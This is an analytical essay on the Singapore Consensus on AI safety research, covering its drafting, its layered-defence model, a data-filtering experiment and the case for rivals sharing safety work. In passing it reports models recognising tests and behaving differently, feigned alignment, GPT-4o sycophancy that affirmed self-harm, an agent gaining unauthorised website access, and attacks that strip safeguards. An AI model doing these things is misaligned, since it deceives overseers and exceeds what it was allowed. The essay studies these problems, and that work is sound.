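# The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research: its layered model and its case for sharing between rivals

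## What the Singapore Consensus is and how it was written

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a research agenda that sets out, by topic, the technical problems that AI scientists from rival companies and countries think most need work if AI systems are to be safe. The government of Singapore has brought those scientists together twice. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) wrote the first edition, published in May 2025, and Casper and Mindermann (2026) updated it fourteen months later in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

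Two ideas organise both editions. The first is defence in depth, the engineering principle of protecting a system with several different safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Both editions accordingly group safety research into measuring risks, building systems and monitoring them in use, and the 2026 edition makes preparing society for failures and misuse a separate area. The second idea is that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest", meaning that even competitors gain from sharing it, or lose little.

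### Why Singapore hosted it

According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, organised the 2025 meeting with support from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The first Singapore Conference on AI, in December 2023, had produced a list of 12 questions about the future of AI, many of them on safety and governance, and the 2025 organisers built on that list.

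In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025), the minister responsible, conceded that Singapore might not make the most advanced chips or originate the most sophisticated models, but argued that it could still choose to contribute. She wanted the day to produce "a roadmap for global AI safety research". She also complained that important research often fails to reach the policy discussions where it is needed. The timing helped attendance because some 8,500 people were in Singapore for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference.

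A year later, she made a more openly commercial case. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) told the second meeting that Singapore cannot outspend the big investors in AI, so it will compete on trust, and that safety is "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She also worried about dependence on a few companies and countries whose systems other governments can neither control nor fully inspect. Freely shared safety knowledge would be of obvious use to Singapore in that position, so its officials have an interest in promoting the idea that rivals should share.

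### The 2025 edition

An Expert Planning Committee of eight academics prepared a consultation draft. Its members were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, the Quebec AI institute; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore; and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The draft combined proposals from earlier research agendas and from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

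The organisers sent this draft to everyone attending the conference. On 26 April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met to discuss it, and the writers then revised it over several rounds, using written and in-person comments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the Singapore AI safety institute's notice announcing the result, is dated 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. Such a quick turnaround for a text with more than 100 contributors suggests that the structure was largely in place before the meeting. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for IMDA, so the host government also took part in the drafting.

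The text soon reached officials. On 28 May, ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations met in Singapore to discuss the science of AI safety, according to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025).

### The 2026 edition

IMDA officials had called the first edition a "living document" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and the revision came within about a year. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* attributes the revision to more capable models, an expected surge in the use of AI agents, and more misuse, including sexual imagery, scams and cyberattacks. Casper and Mindermann add that models anyone can download had come within 3 to 12 months of the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

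The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. The steering committee grew from eight members to 14. All eight original members stayed, and the newcomers were Lee Wan Sie of IMDA; Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers; Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety; and Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, who each head a Shanghai institute. The committee's role also seems to have changed. It had produced the 2025 draft, but in 2026 three lead writers (Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI) wrote the draft, and the committee received it for comment along with the other participants. Rounds of revision followed as before, and the finished text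 appeared in July.

It is a larger package than its predecessor, with a short note for policymakers and a companion report on AI agents. The note regroups the research topics under seven headings, including cyber misuse, child safety and the oversight of automated AI development. The companion report covers current practice more than research. It sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task requires) and interruptibility (people can stop the agent). The report draws on input from the companies that build models and agents, and presents each principle alongside existing rules and guidance in jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. Teo mentioned offers to fund projects that the Consensus prioritised, but she did not name the donors or the amounts.

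### Who contributed

Both editions list their contributors' affiliations, so readers can compare the two lists. The table counts people, including committee members, and a name without a number means one person.

| Employer | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| American AI developers | Google DeepMind (4), Microsoft (2), OpenAI (2), Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Anthropic (2), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
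| Chinese companies | none | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Chinese universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University (8), Chinese Academy of Sciences (2), Shanghai AI Laboratory (2), Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Shanghai AI Laboratory (5), Tsinghua University (3), China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2), Fudan University, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhejiang University |
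| Government AI safety bodies | United Kingdom (3), Japan (2), South Korea (2), EU AI Office, France, Singapore | South Korea (2), EU AI Office, Japan, United Kingdom |

The most striking change is the addition of people from Chinese companies. In 2025 almost everyone on the Chinese side was an academic, so the claim that competitors agreed on research priorities relied, in China's case, on people who didn't work for the competitors. The 2026 list includes someone from each of five Chinese companies, but still no one from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, two of the best-known Chinese developers of downloadable models.

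By contrast, the number of contributors employed by the large American developers fell from eleven in 2025 to six in 2026. xAI had one contributor in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, and none in 2026, when he was listed under the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Neither year's list includes a US federal government official.

Contributors to both editions took part "in their individual capacities", and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers. A Huawei engineer, an OpenAI researcher or an EU AI Office official who comments on a draft does not commit their employer to anything. But the 2026 list does show that people inside these companies were willing to put their names to a common agenda.

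### The International AI Safety Report

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus draw on the *International AI Safety Report*, a larger document with a confusingly similar purpose. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its dangers. The first full edition of the report (Bengio, 2025) appeared in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. They summarise the evidence on what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well the known safeguards work. Outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments. The writers keep full discretion over the content and make no specific policy recommendations.

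The Singapore Consensus builds on that account by turning gaps into research problems, whether the evidence indicates that a safeguard is unreliable or that nobody can yet measure a certain risk. Casper and Mindermann call it an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report. It also takes its layered structure from that report, and its chapter on risk assessment refers to the matching chapter there.

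Tegmark and colleagues describe the report they built on as "backed by 33 governments". That figure matches the number of bodies that nominated members of the report's expert panel, but only 30 of them were countries. The other three were the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Nominating an adviser is also a weak form of backing. Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 edition that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The 2026 panel has members from 29 countries, not including the United States.

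The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report share several contributors. Bengio chairs the Report and sits on the committee of the Consensus. Mindermann advised him on the Report, Casper belonged to its writing group, and Russell, Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to it. Agreement between the two documents therefore doesn't mean that two separate groups of scientists reached the same view.

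### Scope and terms

Both editions cover technical research meant to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leave out research on AI policy. Tegmark and colleagues call technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers also need stronger incentives to use them.

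The Singapore Consensus mainly covers *general-purpose AI*, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. These include chatbots and models that handle images or control robots, but not self-driving cars, which do only one job.

An *AI agent* is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. It acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, using websites or handing work to other agents. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice a person must still carry out, an agent can act on a bad idea itself.

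In the Singapore Consensus, Tegmark and colleagues use *alignment* in a narrower sense than much of the literature does. They mean the activity of creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and they note that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. Bengio and colleagues use the word for a property of a system, its propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Developers can therefore do a great deal of alignment in the first sense and still not know how aligned the resulting system is.

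Bengio and colleagues define an *evaluation* as a systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with, say, only the internet. A *risk threshold* is a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers a particular action once a system exceeds it. Tegmark and colleagues give the example of a system that can substantially help malicious users mount cyberattacks. Its developer might treat that ability as an unacceptable risk and have to reduce it.

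An *open-weight model* is a model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Users can run it without supervision and modify it as they please. It doesn't have to be open source, which also requires sharing things like the code and training data, under terms that let people use and change the model freely. Casper and Mindermann stress that releasing weights is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. The 2025 edition's glossary has no entry for the term, but the 2026 edition adds one.

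### What "consensus" means here

The organisers report no vote in either year. A small group wrote a draft, participants commented, and the writers revised the text until it could, in the words of the 2025 edition, "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Outsiders cannot tell how many participants objected to a passage, or how strongly. Agreement was the aim from the start. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the document was meant "to demonstrate substantial consensus" around important areas of research.

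Many contributors work for organisations devoted entirely to AI safety, and they could be expected to favour more of it. Only about a fifth of the individual contributors in 2026 had been on the equivalent list a year earlier, so the second edition is more a revised text put before a mostly new group than a renewed agreement among the same people.

These people agreed only that certain problems deserve research. That doesn't commit them to a view on how large the risks are, whether a given method will work, or how fast companies should build more capable systems. The 2025 list includes both Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, and employees of the companies competing to build it.

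## How the report arranges safety research in layers

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus organise their research problems by "defence in depth", but neither glossary defines the term. Nuclear engineers, who developed the idea, require that if layers fail, they fail for different reasons, a condition the two editions barely discuss.

### From nuclear plants to AI

Early reactor designers put physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world, but the barriers also needed protection. According to *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, engineers at first used three levels of protection: cautious design, control of abnormal operation, and safety systems for accidents. Experience, including the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, led them to extend the scheme to five levels,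 the fifth being emergency response outside the plant. Each level takes over if the one before it fails.

The scheme depends on the levels being independent. A fire, flood or earthquake can cause an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The tsunami that hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 was such a hazard, and an IAEA mission found that the defence-in-depth provisions against tsunamis had been insufficient. The agency kept the principle, and its later report, as summarised in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, recommended layers different enough that one hazard could not challenge them all at once.

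The best-known image of layered safety is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each barrier is a slice whose holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning errors by front-line workers. Others are latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed design, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*. The image suits accidents better than attacks, because someone who wants to misuse an AI model searches for the holes instead of waiting for them to line up, and can try thousands of times.

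The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus both apply this model to AI. The argument for doing so is that no known safeguard is reliable, so a developer has to combine several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) quotes the Report's conclusion that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

### One hazard, four areas

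If a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon, risk assessment starts with the model and evidence about its use, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Researchers might test the model's knowledge of virology, then run an uplift study to measure how much it helps people plan an attack. The developer compares the results with a risk threshold and decides whether to release the model, and with which safeguards. The 2026 edition treats this hazard as urgent, reporting that leading models have overtaken PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

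In the development layer, developers use the risk estimate and a decision about how the system should behave to build a working system and gather evidence that it meets its specification. Even the specification is hard to write, because some lab protocols serve both harmless and harmful experiments, and an attacker can split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions. Developers can remove dangerous texts from the training data or train the model to refuse. Testers then try to break the system, and the control layer has to cover the weaknesses that remain.

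Control covers the system once it is in use. A filter may block a question about making a pathogen more infectious, and staff may notice a user who keeps rephrasing the question. Records of these events go back to the people who assess risk, so the areas form a loop as well as a sequence.

Societal resilience deals with risks that the developer's safeguards miss. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can prepare for an outbreak. These measures work regardless of how the model behaves, so they are more independent of the other safeguards than those safeguards are of each other.

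If the developer publishes the model's weights, most of the control layer disappears, including the filter and the records. Only the safeguards inside the model and society's preparations remain. The IAEA holds that having several elements of defence does not justify running a nuclear plant without one of them, but a research agenda cannot impose such a rule on AI developers.

### Why assessment is not a barrier

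Risk assessment differs from the other areas because it does not stop anything itself. Physical barriers against intruders at nuclear sites are similar. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* says these barriers are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder and someone still has to respond.

An error in assessment, which is a latent failure in Reason's terms, can therefore weaken everything that depends on the assessment. If testers wrongly conclude that a model knows little virology, its developer has no reason to remove that knowledge or filter questions about it, and governments have less reason to prepare.

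Such errors tend to make models look safer than they are. The 2026 edition points out that a model may be capable of worse behaviour than anything testers find. It gives the example of OpenAI's tests in April 2025, which reportedly missed how excessively its GPT-4o model agreed with users, in some cases affirming self-harm. Tegmark and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release.

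### Where development ends and control begins

Tegmark and colleagues drew the three areas as overlapping circles in the first figure of the 2025 edition. Their example of the overlap between development and control is an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. Building the filter is part of development if "the system" includes the filter, but the filter is a control placed around the system if the term means only the language model.

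The caption misnumbers the areas in this example. It assigns the filter to Area 2 (development) in the first case and Area 1 (risk assessment) in the second, but by the edition's definitions these should be Area 3 (control) and Area 2. A filter that blocks questions does not measure risk, and the caption introduces the example as an overlap between Areas 2 and 3.

The report is inconsistent about where content filters belong. The glossary in both editions counts them among the components of an AI system, which would put them under development, yet both editions discuss filtering a chatbot's answers under control. The 2026 edition presents the areas as a list without the circles, and some topics have moved from one area to another. For example, research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer moved from development in the 2025 edition to control in the 2026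 edition.

The definition matters in practice because a developer that tests a model and its filter together may get a reassuring result that no longer holds once someone downloads or steals the model without the filter. Anyone who counts layers by area could also count the same filter twice.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1 in 1,000 attacks will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

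Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that defeats all three layers at once. That cause alone lets through 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1% of attacks. Each layer also fails for separate reasons 9% of the time, which lets through another 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%. The total is about 1.07%, or 1 attack in 93. More than ten times as many attacks now get through, although each layer is as reliable as before.

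Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness lowers the chance of an attack getting through only to about 1 in 99, because the shared cause still lets through 1 attack in 100. If the shared cause let through half as many attacks, three layers that each still miss 10% would lower the chance to about 1 in 171. Developers can therefore gain more from finding out which weaknesses their safeguards share than from adding another safeguard.

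Both editions include a modest version of this research. They propose combining several control methods and estimating their joint probability of success, for instance when weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in a chain. They also propose that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, cover all the safeguards together. But they offer no method for checking the layers against one another. Nuclear engineers have a more developed procedure. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) specifies what could challenge a plant's safety functions, and through which mechanisms, across all five levels of defence.

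### Which failures AI safeguards share

Dung and Mai asked to what extent seven AI safety techniques might fail under the same conditions. They considered seven conditions, including sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned, and models that behave well in training but dangerously elsewhere.

Three of the techniques have almost all the same weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI model, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They are cheap and easy to combine, but a developer that uses all three has fewer than three independent layers, because they all rely on much the same training process and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

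Other pairs, such as debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, and does not depend on anyone judging answers. If developers can make the two work together, they avoid between them every listed weakness except dangerous behaviour outside training, to which six of the seven techniques are vulnerable.

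Dung and Mai base these judgements on theory and describe them as exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent about Scientist AI, a proposed system that answers questions without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for AI helpers and then train the AI on the results. More importantly, Dung and Mai compared only methods of training and design, so their analysis shows overlap within development but not how often development, control and societal resilience fail together.

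Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, may be a cause that cuts across areas. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues mentioned in passing that systems may act differently when they infer that they are in a simulation. By 2026 this had become one of the main concerns. When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's output referred to being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

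A model that behaves well only in tests could mislead the people who assess its risks, the developers who verify their own work, and those who use test results to decide how closely to monitor it. But some layers would still work. A filter can block a question about pathogens, and a DNA company can refuse an order, even if the model can tell when it is being tested. Neither edition estimates how many failures evaluation awareness might cause.

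Developers may be creating another shared weakness by using AI to oversee AI. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus warns that nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. If a company uses closely related models to write its tests, run them and monitor the finished system, one flaw could affect all three jobs.

### An experiment with more than one layer

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learns dangerous biology is harder to misuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). They left one model's training data unfiltered and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others.

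Their filter searched each document for terms from a list. The stricter version excluded any document with two or more matches, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

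The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that stand in for knowledge useful to an attacker. They excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a version of the test that never showed the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps. This result matters most for open-weight models.

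But a model can use information it never learned in training. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by training the model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal processing. Circuit breaking had the opposite weakness, since even harmless retraining on Wikipedia text quickly undid it. Combining the two safeguards gave better protection across the separate attacks.

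None of the defences stopped an attacker who trained the model further and then asked it questions along with a passage containing the answer. The training probably wore away the circuit breaking, and the passage then made up for the missing knowledge. Safeguards with different weaknesses can therefore all fail if an attacker deals with them one at a time.

The experiment measured knowledge in small models, and answering questions is very different from making a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can find the dangerous passage may not need the model's help. Still, the experiment is direct evidence for layering, and the 2026 edition relies on it when recommending data filtering for open-weight models. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of that edition, was one of the experiment's two lead authors.

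### What changed in 2026

The 2025 Singapore Consensus covered societal resilience in a single paragraph at the end of its chapter on control. The 2026 edition makes it a fourth area, on the grounds that growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is insufficient. Nuclear engineers took a similar step when they added emergency response outside the plant.

The new area also took over ecosystem monitoring, which means tracking AI models, their users and the content they produce across society. Like risk assessment, most of this work supplies information rather than stopping harm directly. Monitoring of individual users and planning for incidents moved there too. The control chapter became narrower and lost its separate entries on off-switches, override procedures and containment, although the companion report on agents covers ways to interrupt them.

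The Singapore Consensus admits that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which is a harder problem for its research agenda. It uses "many" in the executive summary but "some", qualified by "likely", in the chapter on development, and gives no count in either place. These methods are ordinary ones, such as training models to behave safely, testing them with attacks before release and monitoring them afterwards. On sexual abuse imagery, the report describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common safeguards.

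Layers can also fail together for reasons outside the technology. A company in a hurry to release a model can cut back on testing, safety training and monitoring all at once. Dung and Mai list a version of this problem, in which developers may be unwilling to accept a "safety tax", the cost or loss of performance that comes with making a system safe. The IAEA treats quality assurance and safety culture as prerequisites for all five levels of nuclear defence, so it does not expect good equipment to make up for a careless operator.

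The 2026 agenda responds partly by calling for more research into why companies leave safeguards out and how to audit a model quickly. Such studies could help, and so could cheaper safeguards, since companies would have less reason to skip them. But a better method would not have prevented an incident in which the company left the existing one unused. The remedy for those failures is regulation, liability or pressure from customers, and the agenda excludes policy research. The case for funding its research priorities is stronger where no adequate method exists yet, as with making open-weight models resist tampering and designing tests that a model cannot recognise as tests.

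## The argument that rivals can share some safety research

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus begin their case for sharing safety research with rivals with the claim that an AI incident anywhere harms everyone. Some safety advances also give their owners little competitive edge, so a developer loses little by sharing one with a rival and is safer if the rival uses it.

An AI system built in one country can do damage in another. Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that in 2026 an agent from OpenAI, an American company, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. A few well-known incidents can also turn people against a whole technology, as Casper and Mindermann observe of nuclear energy.

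The Singapore Consensus goes further in both editions, claiming that "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur". That is too strong, because a company may win customers from a rival that has just had an accident. Its interest in preventing the accident depends on whether it would lose more than it gained.

### Two definitions of mutual interest

In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues defined areas of mutual interest as research results and other knowledge that AI companies "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". The 2026 edition defines these areas as things that developers "have minimal downside risks in collaborating on".

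The newer definition makes a weaker claim about motives because it requires only that the drawbacks of cooperating be small, whereas the 2025 definition requires the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. A company that loses nothing by sharing may also gain nothing, and then it has no reason to spend its employees' time on sharing.

Some research could still meet the 2025 definition and fail the newer one. For example, a company might lose a lot by warning its rivals about a dangerous flaw, but lose even more by keeping quiet.

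Casper and Mindermann do not follow their own definition consistently. They keep the older language of self-interest when they discuss risk thresholds, and their executive summary includes an exception for "sensitive intellectual property" that the definition omits.

### When sharing pays

The 2025 definition amounts to a condition, although neither edition writes it as a formula. A company gains by sharing a safety result with a rival if

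Δp × L > E + K

Here Δp is the fall in the chance of an incident at the rival, and L is the loss that incident would cause the company doing the sharing. E is the competitive edge the sharing company gives up, and K is the expected loss from the information leaking to people who would misuse it.

Suppose a company has a test that would cut the chance of a serious incident at its rival from 3% to 2%. If such an incident would also cost the company $2 billion in lost business and new restrictions, sharing the test is worth 1 percentage point × $2 billion = $20 million to it. The company should share the test if the lost competitive advantage and the risk of leaks cost it less than that. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

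The benefit of sharing shrinks if the company would also gain business from its rival's accident. If it gained $500 million of new business, its net loss would be $1.5 billion and sharing would be worth $15 million. The benefit disappears if the rival ignores the test, which could easily happen, since developers already leave existing safeguards unused.

Sharing safety research can also give away a larger competitive edge than it appears to, because some of this research makes AI systems more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call these gains "capability externalities". Their example is training a model on human ratings of its answers, which improves both its safety and its performance, so a company that shares such a method also helps its rival build a better product.

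A company that correctly calculates its own interest would still share less than the public would want, because it leaves out harm to other people. If the incident would cost the rest of the world $10 billion, sharing the test would be worth $100 million to them, on top of the $20 million it would be worth to the company. If sharing cost the company $50 million, it would keep the test to itself, even though the total benefit of sharing would be $120 million.

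### Paying for research that does not exist yet

This condition applies to finished results, which their owners have already paid for and can copy at almost no cost. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

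New research is harder because someone has to pay for it. Suppose two companies would each gain $20 million from a safety method that costs $30 million to develop. The method is worth developing, since together they would gain $40 million, but neither company will spend $30 million to gain $20 million. Even if the method cost only $15 million, each would prefer to wait for the other to develop it, because the company that paid would end up $5 million better off and the other $20 million.

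*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses this free-rider problem to explain why companies and countries may spend too little on safety. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something nobody can be kept from using, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A company pays the full cost of making its AI safer but gets only part of the benefit.

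Some parties might still pay for a public good, whatever others do, because they benefit enough from it themselves. Blomquist and colleagues call them a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. In the example above, a company that stood to gain $40 million would fund the $30 million method by itself. A powerful country might do the same, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that powerful countries acting separately could intensify the race to build AI.

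A safety method that its owner keeps secret is what economists call a "club good" rather than a public good, because many can use it but the owner can withhold it. The Consensus makes a reasonable case for publishing some of these methods once they exist. It also calls for more public and private investment in research, but mutual interest alone does not explain why any particular company would pay for it.

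### Which areas the two editions label

Both editions mark certain topics as areas of mutual interest, and their writers note that they have not marked every example.

| Area | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Reason for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Yes | Yes | Developers may find it in their own interest |
| Dangerous-capability assessment | Some of it | Yes, as an area of "shared global interest" | Others can act on a warning (2025) |
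| Incident logging and reporting | Yes | Yes | Everyone can learn from failures |
| Assessment of risk-management frameworks | Yes | No | Developers can compare what works and what fails |
| Training-data filters | No | Yes | Filters are easy to share, and no developer benefits from the harmful content |
| Open-weight risk management | No | Yes | The models cross borders, and no single developer can control them |
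| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | No | Yes | Countries can check agreements without exposing trade secrets |
| Agent protocol standards | No | Yes | The standards work only if the whole industry adopts them |

Tegmark and colleagues wrote that these areas appeared in all three chapters of the 2025 edition, but they labelled none in the chapter on development. In the 2026 edition, that chapter has two, on training-data filters and open-weight models. The introduction still places the areas in the first three chapters, although incident reporting and agent protocols are now in the fourth.

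The reasons for sharing vary in strength. Filters that remove child sexual abuse material from training data fit either definition well, because developers lose little by sharing them and no honest developer wants the material. A filter for bioweapon protocols is riskier to share, since an attacker could use it to learn which information experts consider dangerous.

Companies have a commercial reason to adopt agent protocols, since their products need to work together. Lee reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa, which run separate payment networks, are working with Singapore's central bank on common ways to identify AI agents.

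The argument for sharing is weaker for open-weight models. A company does not necessarily gain by sharing its solutions, even though the models' spread across borders makes the risk a shared problem. A company that sells access to a closed model might even benefit if safety worries drove customers away from open-weight competitors.

### Where cooperation is least risky

Both editions cite Bucknall and colleagues as their main source on what rivals can share. Bengio and Mindermann helped write that paper as well as the Consensus, so the paper is not an independent check on the argument.

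Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers for a country that cooperates with a rival on research. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might expose sensitive information, such as details of the country's digital infrastructure. It might also let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues then assessed verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations for these dangers.

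Verification mechanisms did well because they mostly confirm existing claims, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. Confirming a claim rarely makes AI more capable, and the parties can limit what inspectors learn. There is a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution.

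Verification still carries some risk. An inspector might learn about a data centre's security, and a rival that helped build a verification mechanism might add a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people to find faults. They also warn that designing verification hardware could require detailed knowledge of chips, which countries may not want to share. The 2026 label for hardware-enabled mechanisms is therefore easier to defend when rivals use the mechanisms to check agreements than when they design the chips together.

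Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, did well because they mostly record what all parties already know. They include safety frameworks, risk thresholds and common definitions of an incident, so the paper supports several of the Consensus's labels. The main danger is political, because countries and companies sometimes use standards bodies to promote rules that favour them.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use computing power and general software to build dangerous systems as well as to study safety.

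Evaluations are also riskier to share. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance to find out what it can do, and their techniques can improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks may require secret knowledge. Joint testing can also give a partner privileged access to the model.

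The introductions to both editions nevertheless cite this paper when they list "risk evaluations" among the promising areas for cooperation. The paper only partly supports this. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out all cooperation on evaluations, and they see less danger in testing models for false or biased content or in studying how reliable tests are. But the Consensus uses the term for assessing dangerous capabilities, including cyber, chemical and biological ones, and their warnings matter most for that work.

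The label makes more sense for warnings than for methods. In the 2025 edition's example, a company or country discovers that a new system could help criminals around the world and tells others so they can reduce the risk. It can warn them without revealing how it tested the system. Tegmark and colleagues added that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The 2026 edition omits this caution, and its exception for intellectual property covers trade secrets more clearly than information useful to an attacker.

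Bucknall and colleagues did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area. Their paper can therefore support the 2026 claim that some cooperation carries little risk, but it can't establish the 2025 claim that sharing is in a developer's self-interest.

### How far the aviation analogy goes

Both editions compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on safety information and standards. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues wrote that aircraft manufacturers "voluntarily share data about aircraft accidents". The 2026 edition leaves out "voluntarily", which makes the statement more accurate.

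Much of the sharing in aviation is compulsory. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires a country to open an inquiry when an aircraft from another member country has a serious accident on its territory. Under the treaty's Annex 13, the countries that designed and built the aircraft may take part, and the investigators publish their final report. American regulations also require manufacturers to report certain failures and defects to the Federal Aviation Administration.

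Voluntary reporting adds information that these rules would miss. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. This scheme also depends on the regulator, because the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

Self-interest may not be enough to make companies share safety information. In 2017 Boeing engineers discovered that a cockpit alert did not work on many 737 MAX aircraft, but the company told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after one of the planes crashed in October 2018.

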